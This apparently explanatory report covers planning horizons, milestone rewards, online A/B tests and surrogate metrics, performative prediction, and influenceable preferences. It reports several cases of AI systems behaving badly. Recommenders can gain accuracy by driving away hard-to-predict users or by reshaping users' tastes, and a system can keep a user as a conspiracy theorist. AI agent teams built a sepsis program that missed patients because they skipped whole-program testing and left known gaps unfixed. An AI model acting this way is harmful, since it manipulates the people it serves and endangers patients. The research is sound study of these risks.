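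Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, measured the problem in a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model carried out simulated household tasks through text, such as finding an object, heating it and putting it somewhere. Standard training rewarded the model only if it completed the whole task, and gave every action in an attempt the same credit. After this training, the model completed 76.7 per cent of tasks that need at most four actions and 53.5 per cent of those that need more than seven.

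The gap was traced to two faults in the training signal. At any point in training, 39 to 47 per cent of attempts completed part of the task and then failed, and these received the same reward as attempts that achieved nothing. Credit was also inconsistent. A correct first action received credit when the later actions went well and blame when they didn't. At the peak, more than 40 per cent of the actions that recurred in identical situations received credit in one attempt and blame in another.

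The alternative method splits each attempt at milestones, such as picking up the object, and rewards the actions that lead to each one. It compares those actions only with other attempts that reached the same milestone, so a late mistake no longer counts against good early actions. Success rose by 20 points to 96.8 per cent on short tasks, and by 39 points to 92.9 per cent on long ones. A model with 7 billion parameters also gained more on long tasks, improving by 25 points compared with 11 on short ones.

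Milestones are a form of reward shaping, the practice of adding rewards for partial progress, and they can become a bad proxy for the final goal. When Wang and colleagues kept the milestone comparison but removed the comparison of final outcomes, success on the household tasks fell to 23.4 per cent, because the model had learned actions that reached a milestone and then led to failure. On a shopping task, where each milestone was closer to the real goal, the same change lowered performance by only about 8 points. The method also needs real milestones, since splitting attempts at random points raised average success on the household tasks only from 72.8 to 74.2 per cent. Upkeep would be difficult for this method because neglect has no visible effect in the week it begins.

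Longer tasks also provide fewer successes to learn from. If a task has 50 steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds 98 per cent of the time, the whole task succeeds only 36 per cent of the time. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened tasks in controlled stages and collected more than 3,100 attempts by GPT-5 and Claude models. As the tasks grew longer, poor planning and forgotten instructions became the main causes of failure. The lengths at which those models failed are probably out of date, but small errors will still compound wherever each step depends on the one before.

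### Short plans when the model is inaccurate

A system's planning horizon can differ from the horizon people use to judge its plans. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) judge every plan with a long-sighted discount factor, γ_eval, but let the system plan with a smaller γ. If the system's model of the world is exact, the only possible benefit of a smaller γ is less computation. If the system has estimated its model from limited data, a smaller γ can also produce a better plan, even as judged by γ_eval.

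The reason is overfitting, or mistaking accidents in the data for real patterns. At γ = 0, the system's model of what happens next doesn't affect which policy is optimal. As γ rises, the model matters more, and more policies could be optimal under some possible model. Jiang and colleagues prove that the number of these policies never falls as γ rises. In a problem with 10 situations and two actions, it grows from one to at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. With little data and many candidates, the system is likely to choose a policy that suits the errors in its model. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found in simulation that the number of candidates grows gradually, which makes γ a practical way to control overfitting.

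Jiang and colleagues also bound the loss from using the shorter horizon. With n observations of each action in each situation, known rewards between 0 and R, and probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\text{loss}\;\le\;R\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma_{\text{eval}}}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)+\frac{2R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}}$$

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of situations and actions, and |Π_γ| is the number of candidate policies. The part in large brackets is the difference between the two effective horizons, and it accounts for the loss from neglecting later rewards. The rest accounts for the loss from planning with an inaccurate model. Cutting γ from 0.99 to 0.9 makes this second loss at least a hundred times smaller. More data also shrinks it, so the best γ moves towards γ_eval as data accumulates.

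One experiment used 1,000 randomly generated problems and evaluated plans with a discount factor (γ_eval) of 0.99, an effective horizon of 100 steps. With between 5 and 50 short runs of data, the best γ for planning averaged less than about 0.65, an effective horizon of fewer than three steps, and it rose with the amount of data. The same pattern appeared in a larger problem where the system had an accurate simulator but could simulate only a limited number of futures.

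Recent planners that use neural networks involve a similar trade-off. *HaM-World* (2026) describes a system that predicts the results of a short sequence of actions, takes one real step and then plans again. When its developers varied only how far ahead it planned, the best length was between 6 and 14 steps on all four tasks. At 20 steps, three of the four scores were 9 to 86 per cent lower than at the standard setting of 6, because prediction errors had accumulated.

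These findings don't make short horizons safe in general. In the random problems of Jiang and colleagues, each action leads to one of several randomly chosen situations, so the effects of a bad choice tend to fade quickly, whereas neglected software stays neglected. If the assistant plans with γ below 10/11, it will skip upkeep however much data it has. *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2024) derives a bound that reflects this difference. The loss from short-sightedness is small when actions have little influence on which situation comes next, and zero when they have none, as the contextual bandit assumes.

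### Longer demonstrations for coding agents

Developers also choose a horizon when they train a system by imitation. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) trained versions of an 8-billion-parameter model to copy a stronger model's work at the command line. They cut off the demonstrations after roughly 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 tokens (word fragments), depending on the version, then gave each version eight attempts at every test task.

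| Cut-off (tokens) | Successful attempts | Tasks solved at least once | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 78 | 24 | 10 |
| 8,000 | 97 | 25 | 22 |
| 12,000 | 111 | 29 | 35 |
| 16,000 | 110 | 26 | 51 |

With the last 4,000 tokens of the demonstrations included, 11 tasks improved, with 18 more successes between them, while 13 got worse and lost 19, so the totals barely changed. The clearest gain was on repairing an old Fortran program, where successes rose from three out of eight to seven out of eight. In that task, the build has to fail before anyone can fix it. The longer demonstrations contain more of what the stronger model does after something has gone wrong, while the shorter ones often end before that point.

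The same persistence hurt performance on tasks that a model with less training could already do. The 8,000-token model succeeded in all eight attempts at a web-scraping task, but the 16,000-token model succeeded in only five. In its failed attempts, it often wrote a working script, then broke it or got stuck in repeated corrections while trying to fix a small formatting flaw. With eight attempts per task, a change of one or two successes could be chance, but some losses were larger. Successes on a task involving the version-control program Git fell from seven to three between the two longest cut-offs.

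Dang and colleagues explain the levelling-off much as Jiang and colleagues would. Longer demonstrations leave out less, but their later parts are more varied and harder to learn from a limited number of examples. They acknowledge that this doesn't explain the excessive persistence. Their remedy is to train on the first 8,000 tokens of every demonstration, then continue to 16,000 only on those whose later parts the model already finds most predictable. Keeping the most predictable three quarters gave 126 successes, compared with 110 for training on everything at once.

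They conclude that choosing the right demonstrations matters more than using all of them, but their results support this only in part. Keeping the least predictable three quarters gave just 114 successes, so selection mattered in that case. But keeping the least predictable half gave 120, almost as many as the 122 from the most predictable half. Much of that gain probably came from learning the early part of the work first, or from the extra training in the second stage. None of the cut-offs extends past the end of the task, so even the longest misses any problems the agent's changes later cause for the people who maintain the software.

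## Short tests and long-run results on online platforms

Online platforms are a good place to measure how much worse decisions are when they rely on short-run results. Before Netflix changes how it recommends films, or Google changes how many ads it shows, the company usually runs an *A/B test*, which randomly assigns users to the old or new version and compares what the two groups do. Because the assignment is random, any difference too large to be due to chance comes from the change. Most tests last days or weeks, but a few have run for years, so researchers can compare what a company would have decided from the early results with what happened later.

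*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), the report of a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, describes how online platforms use short tests to predict long-run results. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to over 100,000 tests a year, which typically last from three days to three months. The companies care mostly about results over a quarter or a year, such as how many people still use the service every day, but they can't wait that long for each decision, so they extrapolate from the short test. A platform that launches whatever does best in two-week tests is in effect optimising over a two-week horizon.

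### How often the direction changes

A change that raises use in its second week could lower it in its second year. Most of the workshop's participants didn't think this happens often, and they suspected that published research exaggerates the problem because reversals are more interesting to write about. In 2012, a Microsoft team looked for tests in which a statistically significant result had later become significant in the opposite direction, and found none.

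The most detailed evidence comes from Netflix. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, examined 1,098 new versions from 200 tests of the company's personalisation algorithms. They compared each version's measured effect over 63 days with a prediction based on only the first 14 days. The two results matched (better, worse or no significant difference) about 95 per cent of the time. Relying on the prediction would never have led Netflix to launch a version that did significant harm over the full 63 days.

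The 95 per cent is less impressive given that a rule that always answered "no difference" would have been right 79 per cent of the time, the share of versions that made no significant difference over 63 days. The 95 per cent may also be slightly too high. About 21 per cent of versions had a significant effect over 63 days but only 13.5 per cent were predicted to, so the predictions must have been wrong for at least 7.5 per cent.

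Of the versions that the 14-day prediction favoured, 79 per cent were also significant improvements over 63 days. But the prediction identified only 65 per cent of the improvements detected in the longer test. Zhang and colleagues estimate that Netflix would need about 53 per cent more tests to make up for the missed improvements, and that it could run up to four times as many if each lasted two weeks. On those numbers, the short test is the better policy. However, two months is not very long, and the 63-day average includes the 14 days that the prediction used.

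Over time, effects change in size more often than in direction. When Pinterest added notification badges, daily users rose by 7 per cent at first, but the gain later shrank to 2.5 per cent. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) describes a Microsoft test in which clicks on a changed mail button on msn.com fell as users learned what it now did. Microsoft stopped the test midway to avoid annoying people. Other effects grow. According to the workshop's participants, a change to the ranking of posts on social media takes about a month to produce half of its eventual effect on daily use, so a two-week test would miss more than half of the effect.

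Long tests also suggest that narrow optimisation can produce lasting gains in use. Most large platforms rank posts mainly by *predicted engagement*, the estimated chance that a user will click, like, comment or keep watching. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) collects experiments that gave some users a roughly chronological feed instead. In 2020 this reduced time spent on Facebook by 20 per cent over three months, and on Instagram by 10 per cent. Twitter kept a group on a chronological feed for years, and those users saw about 38 per cent fewer posts a day. These differences slightly overstate the effect of ranking by predicted engagement, because the platforms' normal rankings also take account of quality.

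### Tests that reversed

Sigerson and colleagues list three situations in which reversals are more common: changes to the quality or relevance of content, aggressive charging in games, and some pricing tests. The best-documented cases concern quality. A platform's ranking score often contains *quality terms*, which promote or demote an item for every user based on features such as a clickbait headline.

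Cunningham and colleagues report two such cases, one at Facebook and one at YouTube. Meta's data scientists described a third, about Facebook's notifications, in *Analytics at Meta* (2023). The fourth comes from Microsoft's search engine, Bing. *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance* (Song, Shi and Fu, 2013) examines what happened when the company deliberately made its search results worse.

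| Change for a test group | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality terms | After 1 month, about 0.4% more items viewed | After 2 years, lower overall activity |
| Facebook sent only a few, highly relevant notifications | Use fell | After 1 year, use was higher than in the control group |
| YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | After 3 weeks, watch time was down 0.5% | After 3 months, watch time was up on the control group |
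| Bing showed less relevant results | Users put more effort into refining their searches | Users came back less often |

In all four cases, users needed time to notice how the service had changed. Someone who clicks on an exaggerated headline counts as engaged that day, but may open the app less often after enough disappointments. In the clearest case, Bing, a team that judged the search engine by the number of searches would have concluded that worse results were an improvement, because people had to search again.

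Meta's team kept its notification test going for a year, longer than most teams would have, because it suspected that more satisfied users would eventually use Facebook more. If YouTube had rejected every change that showed lower watch time after three weeks, it would have rejected its demotion of trashy videos and never seen the later gain.

These cases show that reversals happen, but they are weak evidence of the size of the later effects. Cunningham and colleagues take Facebook's two-year result from a book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz and give no figure for the fall. They take YouTube's numbers from a company insider quoted in another book. The early effects were also very small for any one user, although half a per cent of watch time matters a lot to a company of YouTube's size.

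### How Google measured what users learn

*Ads blindness* is users' tendency to ignore ads after seeing poor ones, and *ads sightedness* is the opposite. Google's search-ads group wanted to know how much either was affecting its tests. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* why running the tests for longer didn't work. Showing more ads changes clicks immediately, and that change is usually much larger than the effect of anything users learn later. It also varies with the season and with other updates to the system, and even a small variation can hide the effect of learning.

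They therefore looked for comparisons in which the immediate effect cancels out. In the first design, for up to several months, one group gets the usual ads (A) and another gets a different set-up (B). Then both groups get A. Since the treatment is now the same, any remaining difference in how readily they click must come from their earlier experience. The disadvantage is that this design gives no results until the end.

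The second design gives results every day. Google identified users by cookies, small files that a website stores in the browser. One group of cookies gets B throughout. Another large pool almost always gets A, but each day a new random sample from it gets B for that day only. On any given day, users in the first group and in that day's sample all see B, but only those in the first group are used to it.

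Let M(B|A) be the average number of clicks from users who see B today after a history of A. The long-run effect of switching to B is then

$$M(B|B)-M(A|A)=\underbrace{[M(B|A)-M(A|A)]}_{\text{immediate}}+\underbrace{[M(B|B)-M(B|A)]}_{\text{learned}}$$

Suppose a group of users who see the old number of ads makes 100 clicks a day. A similar group shown more ads makes 110 clicks on its first day, but a group that has seen the extra ads for months makes only 103 a day. The immediate effect is a gain of 10 clicks, the learned effect is a loss of 7, and the long-run gain is 3. An ordinary short test would measure only the immediate effect.

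Google applied the second design to ten changes in the number and ranking of ads. Users' willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level each time, and exponential curves with the same learning rate fitted all ten cases reasonably well. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) report in *Focus on the Long-Term* that whether this willingness rose or fell depended on the quality of the ads users had already seen or clicked, measured by the ad's relevance and the quality of the page behind it. The group used these results to build a model that predicts the learned effect from measurements available in a short test.

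The model rests on few observations, because each one took a study of about three months. Hohnhold and colleagues therefore chose simple, interpretable models, and found the effects of changes to the page design much harder to predict. But the consistent link with quality makes it less likely that the learned effects were an artefact of the method.

In response to the results, Google changed the auction that decides which ads appear in 2011, giving more weight to users' satisfaction after they click. The learned effects were especially strong on smartphones, and over two years the company cut the number of ads in its mobile search results by about 50 per cent. Hohnhold and colleagues, who work for Google, say this was good for both users and the business. Their assessment is not independent, but a company that depends on advertising had little reason to make such a cut if the evidence was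 poor. Google also kept optimising its ads much as before, but added a prediction of the late effect to the objective.

### When a short-run measure can stand in for the long run

Google's model is a *surrogate*, a short-term measurement used to predict a long-term outcome. The idea comes from medicine, where researchers have used counts of a type of white blood cell as a surrogate for deaths from AIDS. Platforms often combine several measurements, such as clicks, watch time and return visits in the first week, into a single prediction called a *surrogate index*.

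Let W be 1 for users who get the new version and 0 for the rest. Let S be the short-run measurements and Y the long-run outcome. The main condition for a valid surrogate is

$$Y \perp W \mid S$$

Y is independent of W given S, meaning that among users with the same short-run measurements (S), knowing who had the new version (W) doesn't help to predict the long-run outcome (Y). In the model in *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies* (Lal, Imbens and Hull, 2026), this follows from assuming that W affects Y only through S.

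If the condition holds, a platform can use older data to learn h(s), the average long-run outcome for users whose short-run measurements are s. As long as the same relation applies to the users in the new test,

$$\mathbb{E}[Y|W{=}1]-\mathbb{E}[Y|W{=}0]=\mathbb{E}[h(S)|W{=}1]-\mathbb{E}[h(S)|W{=}0]$$

The right-hand side needs nothing from the new test except the short-run measurements.

When the condition fails, the index can even get the direction of the effect wrong, which statisticians call the *surrogate paradox*. Suppose sensational headlines raise clicks by two per user, and each extra click normally goes with half an extra visit per month later on. The index predicts one more monthly visit per user. But if the headlines also reduce trust in the platform, which clicks don't measure, and this leads to three fewer monthly visits, the real result is two fewer. Two users with the same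 number of clicks can now be expected to make different numbers of later visits, depending on which headlines they saw. Early output would likewise be a bad surrogate in the upkeep example, because it doesn't measure the state of the software.

Sigerson and colleagues point out that permanent changes violate the condition by definition, because the new version keeps affecting users after the test ends. Statistical methods exist for this case, but they rely on other assumptions about how the effect develops.

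Random noise in the measurements does less damage. Lal and colleagues consider k measurements of one underlying state, such as satisfaction, each with independent noise of the same size. If σ_S² is the variance of the state and σ_E² the variance of the noise, the index recovers on average this fraction of the true effect:

$$\frac{k\,\sigma_S^2}{k\,\sigma_S^2+\sigma_E^2}$$

When the two variances are equal, one measurement recovers half of the effect and nine recover 90 per cent. The estimate is too small but has the right sign, and more measurements improve it. More measurements of clicks wouldn't help with the sensational headlines, because clicks don't measure trust.

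### Pandora's 21-month experiment

The most readily available source for learning h is a platform's ordinary records of what users did, but these are easy to misread. People with a lot of free time click more this week and also come back more next year, even if the clicks do nothing to bring them back. An experiment at the music service Pandora gives an idea of how large such errors can be.

*Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) covers almost 35 million Pandora listeners from June 2014 to April 2016. Nine groups heard different numbers of ads, and the group with the most heard 84 per cent more per hour than the group with the fewest. In the final month, the group with the most ads listened for 2.9 per cent less time than the control group, while the group with the fewest listened for 1.8 per cent more.

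The effect was in the same direction throughout, but by the end it was about three times as large as after one month, and it levelled off only after 12 to 15 months. A company deciding how many ads to play has to weigh the revenue from each ad against the listening it loses, and a month-long test would have greatly understated that loss. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues*, which reports a later Pandora experiment with more than seven million users, found that listening again took over a year to settle, but paid subscriptions settled in less than six months.

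Goli and colleagues then tried to get the same answers without the experiment. They used only the control group, where some listeners happened to hear more ads than others. One set of estimates simply related ads to behaviour, and another adjusted for age, postcode and earlier listening.

| Effect | Experiment | Records alone | Records with adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more ad per hour, on listening time | −2.1% | −3.5% | −6.3% |
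| One more ad per hour, on the chance of having a paid subscription (percentage points) | +0.145 | −0.097 | −0.145 |
| One more two-ad break per hour, on listening time | −4.1% | +1.4% | −4.0% |

Without adjustments, the records gave the wrong sign for two of the three effects. The adjustments corrected one of those signs but made the estimates of the other two effects worse. Without the experiment, Pandora could not have known which estimate had improved. The wrong estimate for subscriptions is even plausible, since Goli and colleagues note that more ads could make the free service worse, so that fewer people grow attached to Pandora and pay for it.

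Advertisers' limits on how often the same person hears an ad were one likely source of error. Someone who listens all day runs out of eligible ads and so hears fewer per hour. In the records, this looks as if hearing fewer ads had made the person listen longer.

These estimates concern the effect of ads, so they don't directly test a surrogate index. But a platform that learns an index from its records has to distinguish causation from correlation in the same kind of data. Netflix's prediction did fairly well, perhaps because the task was easier. Netflix used early values of a measure to predict a longer average of the same measure. Sigerson and colleagues call this an *autosurrogate* and report that it is often hard to beat with more elaborate methods. They expect it to do worse when the outcome is rare, such as a travel booking, or when the product is new.

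### Learning from earlier tests

A safer way to find a surrogate is to look at old tests that measured both the short-run and the long-run effects. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, did this with 307 tests of a recommendation system. They score a short-run metric by how closely its measured effect should track the true long-run effect:

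$$\text{quality}=\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+v/V}}$$

Here ρ is the correlation between the true short-run and long-run effects across tests, V is how much the true short-run effect varies from test to test, and v is the noise in measuring it. The best metric depends on the size of the test. Suppose one metric has a ρ of 0.9 and a v three times V, while another has a ρ of 0.6 and a v a quarter of V. The first scores 0.45 and the second 0.54. With ten times as many users, v falls to a tenth of its value for each metric, and the first scores 0.79 and the second 0.59.

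*Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how Netflix took a similar approach, using 123 past tests to compare a new short-term metric with its old one. The paper reports that Netflix adopted the new metric and had since computed it for 257 tests.

Old tests can also mislead analysts about how short-run effects relate to long-run ones. If chance gives one group users who are slightly more active, that group will look better both in the first week and two months later, so the two effects will appear related even if the change did nothing. Analysts can check for this by shuffling users between the groups at random, which produces the same spurious relation. One way to avoid this is to split each test in two and compare the short-run effect in one half with the long-run effect in the other.

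A surrogate can also stop working because people rely on it. One workshop participant gave the example of a team that finds, in past tests, that users active after 7 days tend to be active after 60. The team could then send everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 would rise, but it would no longer predict activity on day 60 the way it did in the past tests.

### What the agreement figures leave out

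Few platforms have a large and representative collection of long tests. Teams usually stop a test early if its results are very bad or very good, and many platforms reserve their longest tests for their most important launches. Changes that start badly are therefore seldom tested long enough to show a recovery. Short tests also include too many of the most active users and miss anyone who doesn't visit while the test is running. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence on how effects develop is scarce. Their finding that reversals are rare deserves weight, but it rests on the judgement of well-informed people rather than a measured rate.

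Each figure also measures the effect of only one change. Even with 1.8 million listeners in each of Pandora's nine groups, a group's listening had to differ from the control group's by about half a per cent to be distinguishable from chance. If a platform launched a hundred changes that each reduced long-run use by a twentieth of a per cent, almost none of the individual tests would detect the loss, but the changes together would reduce use by nearly 5 per cent. Some companies withhold all recent changes from a group of users for six to twelve months, which can reveal a total loss of that size but not which changes caused it.

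Finally, long-run use is itself a proxy for what is good for users. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking can alter some outcomes, such as how often people say they have experienced harassment, but seldom change satisfaction or well-being enough for an ordinary test to detect. Use and satisfaction rose together in Facebook's notification test, but they may not do so elsewhere. An internal Facebook analysis found that users rated the posts with the widest reach "bad for the world" more often than the average post. At Pandora, each extra ad per hour raised the share of listeners with a paid subscription by about 0.14 percentage points, so a company that optimised for subscriptions, even over 21 months, would have counted it as a success when listeners subscribed because the ads annoyed them.

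## When parts interact and the world responds

Holding most things constant makes an optimisation manageable, but this can fail when the value of one choice depends on another that the system isn't considering, or when people or other systems respond to what the system does.

### Changes that pay only together

Suppose a school is considering double-length lessons and project work, and scores each combination by how much the pupils learn. At present it has neither, and its score is 1. Double-length lessons alone would lower the score to 0, because long lectures bore the pupils. Projects alone would also lower it to 0, because they don't fit into short lessons. Both changes together would raise it to 3. A system that tries one change at a time and keeps only improvements will never make either change, so the score is a deceptive objective for that kind of search.

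Each change alone lowers the score by 1, so adding the separate effects predicts a score of −1 for both changes together, which is 4 too low. Giving the parts different scores wouldn't help, because if f were the sum of a score for x and a score for y, f(0,0) + f(1,1) would equal f(1,0) + f(0,1), and here the two sums are 4 and 0. This problem has *relational structure*, meaning that some of the value depends on how the parts fit together, so scoring each part alone misses it.

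Varying both choices at once can reveal the benefit. If many schools adopt each change at random, those with double-length lessons average 1.5 and the others 0.5, so longer lessons look like a good idea. The first test was misleading because it tried longer lessons only without project work. But 20 yes-or-no choices have more than a million combinations, and nobody can try them all.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) gives an unusually clear example of an improvement that doesn't show up in the overall pattern of choices. In groups of nine, each agent chose which shared resource to request, and a group could complete up to eight jobs. Agents with identical information tended to crowd onto the same resource. When the prompt gave all nine agents the same arbitrary number, groups running on a model called Sol completed 5.12 jobs on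 average. When each agent got a different number, they completed 7.25. The agents requested resource A almost equally often in the two conditions, 160 and 158 times out of 216, and the improvement came from how the choices combined within each group.

### A program that nobody tests as a whole

Safety, too, often depends on how parts interact, since modules that work separately can combine into a dangerous program. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single AI agent with a team of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. The single agent and the team each had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient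 costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500. The 100 test patients included 28 with sepsis, so meeting the first goal meant catching at least 27 of them, which costs at least $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to sacrifice one of the goals.

The manager divided the work into eight modules. With Mythos Preview, the strongest of the five models, the team's program caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program did. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, building a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, the gap was smallest for Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and 12 to 17 points for the others. A developer could not have predicted a team's behaviour from how the same model behaved alone.

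Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to run the complete program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, and to fix the problem once they noticed. Adjusting for these three behaviours removed 84 per cent of the gap. That figure may be too high, because the language model that labelled the behaviours had access to each program's performance, although it had to quote evidence for every label. In the recommender task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

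Having the agents review each other's modules didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, a programmer who was responsible for the whole program and could change any file. Lower safety scores did come with lower costs, but the teams probably didn't choose that trade-off deliberately, since a team that had weighed the two goals would presumably have tested the program first.

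### Predictions that change what they predict

A *performative effect* is a change in the world caused by acting on a prediction about it. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) analyses what happens when developers respond to such effects by retraining their model on new data.

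Let θ be the model's settings and D(θ) the distribution of data that the world produces once the model is in use. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures the model's error on a data point z. Perdomo and colleagues distinguish the best point from a stable point:

$$\theta_{\text{best}}\in\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)\qquad\qquad\theta_{\text{stable}}\in\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_{\text{stable}})}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

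At the best point, the model has the lowest loss when each model is measured on the data it would itself bring about. At a stable point, the model has the lowest loss on the present data, so retraining returns the same model even if a different one would change the world in a way that reduced the loss.

Suppose a platform estimates that a user wants a certain kind of content with probability θ, and gives that content a share θ of the feed. Exposure affects taste, so the true probability becomes 0.2 + 0.5θ. Each time the platform retrains, it sets θ to the probability it has just observed. Starting from 0, θ rises to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.35, and settles at 0.4. The predictions are then accurate, but exposure has doubled the true probability from 0.2. The platform treats taste as fixed in every round, so the effect of exposure lies outside its model horizon. The data it collects at θ = 0.4 would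 be the same if users had always had that taste.

The stable point in this example is not the best point. Let y be 1 if a user wants an item and 0 otherwise, and let p = 0.2 + 0.5θ be the chance that y is 1. The average squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(y-\theta)^2\right]=p-2p\theta+\theta^2=0.2+0.1\,\theta$$

The error is lowest, at 0.20, when θ = 0, where the platform shows none of the content and wrongly predicts that nobody wants it. The error is higher at the stable point, at 0.24, because a common taste is harder to predict than a rare one. The "best" model is therefore the one with the lowest loss, which is not a measure of what is good for users. In Perdomo and colleagues' example of a biased coin, the best model instead exaggerates the coin's bias, because this makes the coin more biased and so more predictable.

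### When retraining settles, and where

Retraining settles down if the world responds weakly enough. Let ε be the most that the data can shift when θ changes by one unit. Let c be the minimum curvature of the loss, and let β limit how quickly the slope of the loss changes with θ or with the data. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

$$\varepsilon<\frac{c}{\beta}$$

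According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of this research, each retraining multiplies the remaining distance to the stable point by at most εβ/c. In the feed example, c and β are both 2 and ε is 0.5, so the distance halves each time. If taste were 0.2 + θ instead, every retraining would raise θ by 0.2 until the content filled the feed.

Some problems have no stable point. A traffic app might estimate the chance of a jam on a certain road, and drivers might avoid the road whenever the estimate is at least one half. If the app predicts a jam, the road stays empty, so retraining moves the estimate to 0. Everyone then takes the road and it jams, so the next retraining moves the estimate to 1. Perdomo and colleagues use the same mathematical example. The best estimate in it is one half, but retraining never finds it.

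*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that retraining can also settle on the worst model available. In a version of its example with simple numbers, the model's parameter θ lies between −1 and 1, the loss is θ²/2 − θz, and the world responds with z = 0.75θ. A developer who treats z as fixed minimises the loss by setting θ equal to z, so each retraining multiplies θ by 0.75 and moves it towards 0. But substituting 0.75θ for z gives an actual loss of −θ²/4, which is highest at 0. Each retraining therefore increases the actual loss, even though it minimises the loss on the latest data.

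This can happen even when the response is weak enough for retraining to converge. Perdomo and colleagues had proved that the best and stable points lie within 2Lε/c of each other, where L is an upper bound on how quickly the loss changes with the data. In the example of Miller and colleagues, that distance is too large for the guarantee to be useful. They propose estimating how the data respond to θ and including that response in the optimisation. For the feed, this would mean suppressing users' taste to predict it better. Modelling the response more accurately therefore raises the question of whether the system should be allowed to exploit it.

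### Incentives that training can uncover

Rewarding a system only for immediate results can fail to prevent such exploitation, as Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) found in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. They use the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for a change that an algorithm's behaviour causes in its own later data. A news recommender scored on accuracy could raise its score by predicting clicks better, or by driving away the users whose clicks are hard to predict. The incentive to drive them away is *hidden* if the training method gives the recommender no way to learn that doing so raises its score.

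Krueger and colleagues tested this with a game in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next one by a full point, so it represents any action that gives up reward now to improve the agent's future data. An agent with a discount factor of 0 should never cooperate, and ordinary training produced agents that almost never did. The researchers then added an outer loop that trained many agents side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations often learned to cooperate, even though the rewards and the discount factor had not changed.

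Agents learned to cooperate even when the outer loop compared results over only one step, so comparing results over several steps does not fully explain the cooperation. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous move too, so its present reward tends to be higher and the outer loop is more likely to copy it. Some agents also learned to cooperate without an outer loop. In three of five runs of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, an agent with a discount factor of 0 kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time.

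Moving the agents between separate copies of the game, so that another agent collected the benefit of each investment, removed most of the cooperation. The same method did not work in a simulated news service, where the outer loop made predictions more accurate but also changed users' interests faster and further. The simulation can't show that real recommenders do this, because Krueger and colleagues programmed users to become more interested in whatever they saw. The game shows that a discount factor of 0 doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour. A platform that trains myopic rankers and keeps whichever do best in its A/B tests also has an outer loop.

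### Preferences before and after the change

When a system changes what people want, it also changes the standard they judge it by. In the feed example, a share of 0.2 matches users' taste before any exposure, and 0.4 matches the taste they end up with. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines which preferences should count, using a model in which a person's reward function can change over time.

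In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates the first one and rates it at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one at +100. If the objective adds up the ratings Bob gives at each step, the best policy for any horizon longer than two steps is to keep showing him conspiracy theories.

Using Bob's initial preferences throughout would prevent this, unless he starts out as a conspiracy theorist. In that case, the system will keep him one and draw him back if he ever changes his mind. Initial preferences can also make people miserable. In an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life. A system that serves this ambition will persuade him to write poetry and keep him writing it even after he comes to hate it.

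Judging the system by the person's final preferences gives it even more freedom, since any manipulation is acceptable if the person ends up approving of the result. A much stricter rule permits a policy only if every version of the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing. In Bob's case, only doing nothing meets this rule. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including these two, and find that each either risks harmful influence or is too cautious to be useful.

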